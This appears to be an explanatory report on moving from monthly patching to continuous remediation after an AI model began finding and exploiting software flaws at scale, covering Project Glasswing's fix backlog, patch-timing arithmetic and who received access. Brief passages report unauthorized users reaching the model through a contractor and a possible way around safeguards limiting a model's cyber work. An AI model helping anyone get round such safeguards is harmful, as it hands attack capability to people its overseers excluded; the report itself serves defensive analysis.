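Continuous remediation means finding, ranking, fixing and rechecking vulnerabilities all the time, instead of installing fixes in scheduled batches. It could probably replace the monthly batch for browsers, cloud services and most office computers. For equipment that owners can rarely shut down, it is more likely to mean a faster emergency procedure alongside the old schedule. Project Glasswing's record suggests that the main shortage is of people to check reports and write fixes, although much of the advice after Mythos Preview was about speed.

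### Who called for it

When Anthropic advised shorter patch cycles in April, it also wanted software makers to release fixes sooner. They usually depart from their normal schedule only when attackers are already using a flaw, and Anthropic thought this might have to change. It repeated the advice in May, acknowledging that it was not new, and added that software makers should put more pressure on customers who still run versions with known flaws.

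The most detailed plan was *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The Alliance drafted it with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, by 12 April and released it on 1 May. The paper calls for continuous patching, but it asks only that security teams have enough capacity within 45 days to sort and install a large number of patches from the companies using Mythos Preview.

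The bigger change is a permanent "vulnerability operations" (VulnOps) team, which would search for zero-days in all the software an organisation uses, including other companies' products, and automate the repairs. The briefing allows a year for this, with the caveat that its timetable is aggressive and may prove unrealistic.

The UK's NCSC gave a similar warning at about the same time. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expected AI to expose weaknesses that had built up while the industry pursued short-term gains, causing a "patch wave", or rush of updates. Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that the agency told organisations to start with internet-facing systems, then work inwards, and to switch on automatic updates that don't interrupt service. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* adds that some old technologies may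 no longer be viable if nobody can secure them.

The best evidence for patching quickly came in June from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which measured how long Mythos Preview took to turn recent patches into exploits. The model built eight working exploits from 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and finished the first in just under an hour. Mozilla publishes each fix in its source code before it ships the updated browser, and in that first case users would have waited another 18 days for the update. The model also built eight exploits from 21 Windows patches for a total of $15,700, without seeing the Windows source code.

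The researchers, who work with Anthropic, concluded that monthly releases and rollouts lasting several weeks are no longer adequate. They did not test whole attacks, in which an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, outside the browser, and the Windows exploits need an attacker who already has an account on the machine. But the old schedule relied heavily on exploits being slow to build, which no longer seems a safe assumption for a lot of software.

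### The five steps

The process is fairly ordinary. The Government of Canada, for example, bases its vulnerability management guideline partly on an older NIST guide that treats patching as preventive maintenance. With continuous remediation, however, each step starts when there is something to do rather than on a scheduled date.

A parcel company might work through it like this:

1. Inventory: the company keeps a list of its software, including the components inside each program.
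2. Discovery: on a Tuesday morning, a supplier's notice reveals a serious flaw in a library that opens image files. The list shows the library in three places: the website where customers upload photos of damaged parcels, a program for staff expenses, and the handheld scanners in the warehouses.
3. Ranking: the website comes first, because any stranger can send it an image. The expenses program can wait a week.
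4. Fix or compensating control: staff patch the website that afternoon. The scanners' manufacturer has no patch yet, so they block the scanners from receiving images.
5. Retest: they check that the website is really running the new version, send it a malformed image to see what happens, and look for signs of an earlier break-in.

The scanners stay on the list until a patch arrives or the company replaces them. Under periodic patching, the company would have left the website unpatched until the monthly maintenance weekend, like everything else.

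For the third step, the NCSC recommended Stakeholder Specific Vulnerability Categorisation. Older methods produce a severity score, but this one uses a few questions to decide, for example, whether to fix a flaw now or at the next routine update. CISA's four questions for federal agencies work in much the same way.

An installed patch may not take effect until the machine restarts, and this last step is easy to skip. According to Xiao and colleagues, Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. A security team that marked the patch as complete on day seven would be wrong about any laptop whose owner was still postponing the restart.

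### Illustration 1: what a shorter cycle gains

Suppose an organisation starts a round of patching every T days, and each patch takes L days to test and deploy. If patches come out at random times, each one waits an average of T/2 days before work on it starts. The average exposure after a patch comes out is therefore T/2 + L days.

With a 30-day patching cycle, the average wait for the next cycle is 15 days, and 10 days of testing and deployment bring the total to 25. A weekly cycle cuts the average wait to 3.5 days and the total to 13.5, most of which is testing and deployment. Going from weekly to daily would save only another three days, whereas cutting testing and deployment from 10 days to 3 would save seven.

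Attackers need time too, so the early days of exposure matter less than the later ones. The last two columns of this table count only the days after an attacker has a working exploit:

| Cycle (T) | Testing and deployment (L) | Average exposure | Days open to an exploit that takes 14 days to build | Days open to an exploit that takes 1 day to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 25 days | 11.3 | 24 |
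| 7 days | 10 days | 13.5 days | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| 1 day | 10 days | 10.5 days | 0 | 9.5 |
| 7 days | 3 days | 6.5 days | 0 | 5.5 |

Weekly patching would have removed nearly all the danger from known flaws when exploits took two weeks to develop, but it removes only about half when they take one day. An organisation that moves to weekly patching without changing its testing process may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

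The formula also leaves out delays that customers can't control. Microsoft publishes most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so a company that starts work the same day has no half-cycle wait to eliminate. In the Firefox cases, the fix had been visible in the source code for a median of 19 days before the release, and nobody could have shortened that delay by patching faster.

### Illustration 2: a backlog that grows

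Suppose 100 findings arrive each week and a team fixes 80. The backlog grows by 20 a week, or 1,040 in a year. At 80 fixes a week, that is 13 weeks of work, so a new finding at the back of the queue would wait three months even if the company patched every week.

Ranking the findings would help this team more than a shorter cycle. At the agency CISA studied, about 60% of flaws could wait for the next system upgrade. If the same were true here, only 40 of the 100 weekly findings would need prompt attention, which the team could easily handle. The other 60 would pile up, at 3,120 a year, until the upgrades came, so a company that kept postponing its upgrades would still have a backlog.

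### Glasswing's find and fix counts

Project Glasswing has a backlog of this kind. At the launch in April, maintainers had fully patched under 1% of the flaws the model had found. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity. Anthropic did not give a total for how many the partners had fixed. Mozilla was one of the faster partners, fixing 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, although the Cloud Security Alliance notes that only three of those warranted an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

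Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. The day after the first figures appeared, Coopersmith (2026) copied them to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
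| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both shares rose, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 149 a week, while maintainers patched about 23 a week. That is roughly 15 fixes for every 100 new reports, far worse than the 80 in the illustration. The pace of fixing did not pick up either. Garrity recorded 421 patches on the dashboard around the end of August, which works out at about 24 a week before then and 21 a week afterwards. (The lower figure of 202 fixes came from Anthropic's itemised ledger, which Garrity could not reconcile with the dashboard.)

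These counts are rough. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws, although they confirmed 94% of the ones they reviewed as real. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic can also miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some November totals fell because the company had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn reports.

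In the spring, Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "weird" that almost nothing had been patched, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic had said the number of patches was low because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public, some patches were not being counted, and the people who had to write patches were overloaded.

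The first reason is now much weaker. Every report sent by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by late August, and even if all 629 patches recorded by November were for those reports, only 39% of the reports would have been patched. Overload is the more convincing explanation, since some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down so they could catch up.

The unfixed flaws may be less serious than the early announcements implied. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data. Long delays also waste effort, as in 18 cases where maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

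By November, the published records included flaws in some specialised software, such as open62541, a library that industrial equipment uses to exchange data, and DHIS2, a system that many health ministries use to manage their data. But Anthropic acknowledges that a fix may not be widely installed even after the maintainers release it.

### How far AI-written patches help

If the same models could write the fixes, the backlog might shrink. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that by June many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes repairs. In the tool's first three weeks, Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

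That is about 700 a week, or some 30 times the rate in the open-source programme. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who must first check whether an outside report is correct. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were. Still, it suggests that a weaker model with an engineer ready to approve its patches may get more flaws fixed than a stronger model that sends reports to an overworked volunteer.

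A person still has to approve the patches. In the tests on smart contracts, one model's repairs stopped nearly every attack but usually blocked legitimate users too, a fault that a security test alone would miss. Reviewing a good patch is normally quicker than writing one, so AI can save time even when a person checks every patch, but the amount saved depends on how many of the patches are good.

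Writing patches faster with AI also does little to reduce N-day exposure, which begins after a patch is released. Suppose a model cuts the time to write a fix from 14 days to one. The flaw spends 13 fewer days without a patch, which is a real gain if an attacker already knows about it. But a customer with a monthly patch cycle and a 10-day testing process will still be exposed for an average of 25 days after the release. If the model writes many more patches, that customer also has more to test. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly concluded that AI speeds up patch writing but the overall burden on defenders still grows.

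AI could help customers more by shortening patch testing. The briefing suggests using coding agents to sort and test patches, for example by running a company's billing software before and after an update and comparing the invoices. For ordinary business software, this may be their most valuable use. It would save less time on an infusion pump or a grid controller, where testing is only one of several delays.

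Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that, in later guidance, the NCSC considered using AI to look for flaws effective only where an organisation can filter out false alarms, fix the real flaws and address their underlying causes. The agency also warned that sending source code to an outside AI company may breach contracts or expose trade secrets.

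### When the update does the damage

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many of the machines could not start properly, so staff had to repair them one at a time. The update contained new data for detecting attacks, not a fix for a vulnerability, but any update that reaches every computer at once carries the same danger. An organisation that installs updates sooner also has less chance to learn from crashes elsewhere.

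The usual answer is to update in stages. A company might send a patch to 1% of its computers, wait a few hours, and continue if nothing has gone wrong. That would very likely have contained the CrowdStrike fault, because the affected machines crashed almost immediately. It would not catch a fault that appears only when the accounts department closes its books at the end of the month. Updating in stages also takes time, such as 11 days in Windows Autopatch, and those days are part of L.

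The Cloud Security Alliance therefore asked organisations to reconsider how much downtime they will accept. This seems right for many office systems. An online shop that refuses to close for 20 minutes at 3 a.m. to install a patch runs a growing risk that an attack will shut it down for a week. But the trade-off depends on what the system does, and a power company or a hospital ward may reasonably decide differently.

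Attackers can also hide malicious code in an update. Some companies therefore wait several days before adopting a new version of an open-source component, hoping someone else will notice a problem first. The briefing says this wait conflicts with its own advice to patch faster, and leaves the choice to each organisation. A company could reasonably skip the wait when the new version fixes a dangerous flaw in an exposed system, and keep it for updates that only add features.

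### Choosing which flaws to fix first

Attackers use only a small share of public vulnerabilities, so a team that quickly fixes the right few may be safer than one that fixes everything a bit sooner. CISA built its June directive on this idea. Chris Butera, one of the officials responsible, told reporters that the directive should free up time for the most urgent flaws while leaving lower-risk ones on a more regular cycle, CyberScoop reported. CISA therefore wanted to keep periodic patching for most flaws.

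Rankings often rely on how hard a flaw is to exploit, which Mythos-class models have changed. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the June study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview found a way to trigger 13 of those 14 and used one of the "unlikely" ones to take full control of the machine. Microsoft's ratings seem to need recalibrating because they reflect what human researchers find difficult, but this doesn't show that they were worthless, since triggering a flaw may only crash the computer.

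Other criteria for ranking flaws have held up better. A flaw in a program that no outsider can reach is still less urgent than the same flaw on a public website, however easy the exploit becomes to develop. Under FedRAMP's new rules, the US government's cloud providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence to the contrary, but they may still consider whether anyone can reach the flaw over the internet.

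### Needing fewer patches

Whitehouse, who had warned of the patch wave, argued in the Risky Business podcast episode *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* that patching faster would not be enough. Organisations would also have to expose less of their technology to the internet and design it better. Frenkel had made a similar argument about power plants, and both approaches offer some protection against zero-days.

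One of the cheaper measures is egress filtering, which limits the outside addresses a server may contact. In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, by getting servers to fetch malicious code from the attackers' machines. A server that could not contact unknown addresses could not fetch the code. The Cloud Security Alliance says egress filtering blocked every public exploit for the flaw. A company that already filtered outbound traffic this way could take longer to patch with much less risk.

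Software makers can go further by removing whole types of flaw. Many of the bugs on Anthropic's dashboard involve a program reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it, and languages such as Rust prevent most mistakes of this kind. Xiao and colleagues consider this a more durable answer than faster patching, because it leaves fewer flaws to patch. It is slow, because developers must rewrite old code and users must then install the new version. Some flaws will also remain, because a web server must accept requests from strangers whatever language it is written in.

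Security has to depend mostly on design where no patch is possible, as with some of the controllers, medical devices and smart contracts described earlier. The NCSC advised bringing such systems back under a supplier's support or replacing them.

The Cloud Security Alliance also cautioned that although the time needed to build an exploit had fallen sharply by 2026, the harm from exploits had not risen in proportion. Many of the worst incidents of recent years began with stolen passwords, deceived employees or compromised suppliers, and faster patching would not have prevented them. A security team that puts all its new money into patching may have less left to defend against the attacks it is more likely to face.

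### Release schedules and official deadlines since April

Some software makers have already sped up patching. Mozilla now releases Firefox's small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Microsoft kept its monthly patch day but, from May, turned on "hotpatching" by default for eligible computers that organisations manage through its services, according to a cyber alert from NHS England. A hotpatch takes effect without a restart, which removes one of the most common reasons for delaying a patch. Microsoft had announced the change before Mythos Preview, so the two may be unrelated.

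Other companies mainly released more fixes. Anthropic said in May that a recent Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This is the patch wave that Whitehouse predicted. It eventually makes the products safer, but gives customers more to install.

Official deadlines have also moved, mostly in the United States. CISA's three-day limit covers only the most dangerous flaws, and less urgent ones have up to 60 days, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). An agency can leave a flaw until the next major upgrade if the system is not publicly exposed, attackers are not known to be using the flaw, and they could not automate an attack on it. Butera said CISA decided against a 24-hour limit because it wanted a fast limit that agencies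 could meet. Three days is still long compared with the hour Mythos Preview needed for its first Firefox exploit, so agencies will need other protections until they patch.

In June, the UK government (2026) renamed its "Patching" security standard "Patching & Exposure Management" and added continuous threat monitoring and automated tools to it.

FedRAMP moved furthest from the monthly cycle. It called monthly vulnerability scans, which most of its older approved services relied on, "insufficient", and brought forward the date for new rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. Providers that miss the date can keep their approval under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. The new rules do not require a patch in every case. A provider can instead cut a flaw off from the internet, or make it impossible to attack automatically, and then take longer over the full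 repair.

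## Who was given the model for defence, and who was left out?

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to large technology companies, a bank and organisations that maintain widely used software. None of those it named in April was a utility, a hospital or a crypto company. Power, water and health organisations joined them in June, and since October most infrastructure operators have been able to apply for newer models. But few measures since April have given small operators staff or money to fix the flaws the models find.

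### The first members

Anthropic named twelve launch members, including itself. The other eleven were:

- cloud, software and device companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft
- makers of chips and network equipment: Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA
- security companies: CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- a bank, JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects

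Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations in the first group, so hospitals or utilities could have been among them, but probably very few, if any. Anthropic later wrote that power, water and health care "weren't well represented", and Tech Brew described the members as about 50 technology and finance companies plus the Pentagon. Coinbase was still talking to Anthropic about the model in April.

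Operational technology companies were unhappy about being left out. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported in May that they and their industry groups were pressing for access. One of its four anonymous sources said the people who chose the first members "weren't thinking in those terms". American Water, one of the largest US water utilities, had discussed Mythos with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

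### Why software makers came first

Anthropic wanted to start with what it called "foundational systems", which make up a large share of what attackers can target worldwide. A hospital that finds a flaw in Windows can only report it to Microsoft and wait for a patch, but if Microsoft finds the flaw, it can write the patch and offer it to every hospital at once.

The number of operators is another reason for this approach. The American Public Power Association (2026) represents 2,000 community-owned electric utilities, and the American Hospital Association has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other health organisations (*AHA and West Health Launch National Accelerator*). If all of them had scanned the same products in April, many would have sent duplicate reports to already overloaded maintainers.

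The objection is that these fixes help least where operators have old or specialised systems. A controller in a pumping station may run code that no launch member wrote, or software too old to patch. These operators may be worse off for a while, since attackers can study each published patch.

Giving those operators the model would have helped only partly. Anthropic expected members to test compiled programs as well as source code, so a hospital might have found a flaw in an infusion pump and isolated the pump, but it could not have repaired the software. The most useful additions would probably have been the manufacturers of pumps and controllers, who have the source code and can change it.

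Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official who now works for the security company Halcyon, told Nextgov/FCW that companies also needed to think about where to start once they had access. A utility that receives 300 findings has to know which could affect the power supply, and the model may lack information about how the utility's equipment fits together.

### The risk of letting more people in

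In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A group of 50 leaves almost all of them without the model. But each new member adds employees, contractors and computers through which an outsider might reach the model.

Suppose each member has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider in, and these chances are independent. With 50 members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 22%. With 200 it is about 63%, and with 200,000 a leak is practically certain. The 0.5% is invented, but for any similar figure, whoever runs a programme large enough to reach most defenders would have to expect leaks and be able to limit the damage.

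Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to the model on 7 April, its first day, and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

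Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own were affected. The case is weaker evidence against enlarging Glasswing than it seems, because the reported route ran through one of Anthropic's contractors and would still have been open if fewer hospitals or banks had been admitted.

The episode also made the choice of members look worse. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that even CISA reportedly lacked access while the forum group had it.

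Others worried about who was choosing the recipients. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for Mythos Preview, and that restricting access let AI companies earn money from models they considered too dangerous to sell openly. Once the free credits ran out, Glasswing members would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. A rural hospital is a less attractive customer than a bank, and probably harder to vet, though none of this shows that Anthropic chose members for profit.

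### Sharing the findings instead

Members could also help outsiders without giving them the model, by telling them what it had found, though their agreements with Anthropic restricted this at first. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, asked Anthropic to drop the restriction, arguing that a large utility or hospital with access should be able to warn smaller ones that use similar software (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026)).

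Anthropic loosened the rules in mid-May to let members share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed the usual norms for disclosing flaws. Anthropic said the members themselves had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared that attackers would target them (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*).

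That fear was reasonable, because if a bank tells 2,000 utilities about a flaw that has no patch, one of them may well leak it. Sharing works best when the recipients can do something immediately, such as block a connection.

The new rules left sharing up to each member, so a small hospital could now be warned but had no right to a warning. Gottheimer's example also assumed that a large utility or hospital had access to the model, but it's possible that none did in May.

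### What small operators could get

Several later measures reached closer to small operators, but most offered tools or information:

| Measure | What a small utility or hospital could get | Staff or money to fix flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing expansion, 2 June | Patches from more of its suppliers, and the model if Anthropic admits it | No, although credits may cover use of the model |
| Executive order, 2 June | Easier access to security tools, if agencies arrange it | No dedicated funding |
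| Gold Eagle, 14 July | Ranked information about threats and fixes | None announced |
| Mythos 5 in security products, from 21 August | Findings and suggested patches through products it pays for | No |
| Cyber Verification Program, expanded 6 October | Newer Mythos models for defensive work, on a paid plan | No |
| Project Lifeline 250, 26 October | Free security services, for rural hospitals in South Carolina | Free help for six months |

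#### The June expansion

Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. They work in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Many are vendors whose code other organisations depend on, which partly answers the objection about specialised systems.

Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The 2,000 community-owned utilities together serve just over 55 million, so an attack on any one of them would affect far fewer. An attack on a company that supplies control software to hundreds of utilities might affect close to 100 million. Small operators were therefore still likely to benefit mainly through their suppliers.

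Anthropic did not publish the full list. The Financial Times named NATO, Samsung, the login company Okta and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the newcomers, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing to Power Grids, Hospitals, and Water Systems*. None of these four runs a power grid or a hospital.

#### The executive order

President Trump signed an order on AI security hours after Anthropic announced the expansion, CyberScoop reported. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance. Among other things, these were to make it easier for operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" to get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models "where appropriate".

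The order offered much less help with repairs. Trump told the federal budget office to look for existing grant money, but only for applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. A hospital that wants to pay someone to install patches does not seem to qualify. Trump also ordered that more security specialists be hired through the US Tech Force, but he did not assign any of them to local operators. All of this depends on Congress providing the money, and the order gives hospitals no right to demand help.

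Under another part of the order, AI companies could voluntarily let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The government would also help choose those partners, so companies and officials would share the power that Axios had described.

#### The suspension of the newer models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said officials were concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's cybersecurity work. The company called the problem narrow.

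Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the concern came from Amazon, a Glasswing member, and that the administration thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for organisations on a government list that he could change at any time. The remaining restrictions ended on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

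Small American hospitals probably lost little, since few would have rebuilt their defences around a three-day-old model and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The precedent matters more to operators abroad, including Glasswing's new foreign members. A European utility that relies on an American model to check its software now has to plan for losing access to that model overnight.

#### Gold Eagle

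Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Trump's order called for, is supposed to check reported flaws, tell defenders which ones to fix first and stop organisations from scanning the same software twice. The White House (2026) said at the launch in July that the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws from several industries.

A reliable ranking would save a small utility's only technician a lot of sorting, but the technician would still have to make the repairs. The White House said Gold Eagle would use the government's existing resources.

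It was also unclear whether small operators could use Gold Eagle. The law firm McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* notes that the system was not open to the public and that nobody had explained how it would work. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection matters here because a central list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to attackers.

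Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch.

#### Mythos inside other products

In August Anthropic tried a different approach to the access dilemma by working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from people who can give the model instructions directly. If a security product runs the model in the background and returns only a list of suggested patches, a customer can't ask the model to write an exploit.

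This is probably the most practical route for an operator with no security team, although it depends on the product restricting the model to its task. Anthropic also let business customers use Mythos 5 in Claude Security, but that tool scans code the customer owns, and a small hospital owns very little of the code it runs. The $35 million in credits that Anthropic announced at the same time was for organisations that help secure open-source software, so operators would benefit only indirectly.

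#### The Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program had until then relaxed the safeguards on less capable Claude models for approved security professionals. On 6 October Anthropic extended it to Mythos 5.1 and divided it into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
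| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks, building exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but demand was causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access. It expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a utility for the highest tier. Still, a small utility could now apply for a successor to the model Anthropic had kept from nearly everyone six months earlier.

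Applicants for Defense Access need a paid plan and must confirm that they use multifactor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December their authentication must also resist phishing, and they can no longer use long-lived keys. These conditions are sensible for a dangerous tool, but the operators who most need help may be unable to meet them.

The program provides no staff. A hospital without a security team could hire a firm that uses Claude on its behalf, if Anthropic has approved the firm's service. The firm's employees must review the work before the hospital sees it, which should remove some false alarms. The hospital would have to pay for this, and Edathumparampil told Becker's Hospital Review that many health systems operate on thin or negative margins.

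### Help with the work itself

Project Lifeline 250 comes closest to offering small hospitals practical help. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the US health department launched it on 26 October, according to *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026). Technology companies will provide free security services to rural hospitals in South Carolina for six months. *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) traces the idea to an earlier project for water utilities in Texas.

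Hospitals elsewhere mostly get advice. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, presents the office's work as part of carrying out Trump's order. It recommends two industry guides, along with a set of voluntary security goals and a toolkit hospitals can use to measure themselves against those goals. The guides cover the risks of AI that hospitals buy or run, so they may be of little use to a hospital with a backlog of unapplied patches.

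Small electric utilities can get a standalone assessment through a programme that the American Public Power Association runs with money from the Department of Energy. It examines their office and control systems and their security policies. S&P Global reported that participants could earn a gold, platinum or diamond designation. An assessment may help a manager persuade the town council to pay for another technician, but the utility still has to find the money.

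### Results from operators

By early December, no utility or hospital seems to have published how many flaws it had found or fixed with a Mythos-class model. Anthropic's totals for Glasswing do not separate operators from software companies. The lack of published figures is weak evidence that the model failed to help these operators, since most joined in June at the earliest and have good reason not to advertise their weaknesses.

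Hospitals have mostly spoken publicly about preparing to install fixes made by others. In May, UNC Health was working with suppliers that were preparing updates based on the new models' findings, and had begun talking to clinical staff about installing them at shorter notice. Jefferson Health, a hospital group in Philadelphia, wanted same-day patching. Robert Eardley of University Hospitals in Cleveland expected to need fully automated testing to keep up with software that might change every night. The executives described these plans to Becker's but gave no figures on how much faster they had become.

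The six-month South Carolina project, which ends in late April 2027, may produce better evidence. Its organisers intend to evaluate the tools for nationwide use, according to *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (Muoio, 2026).
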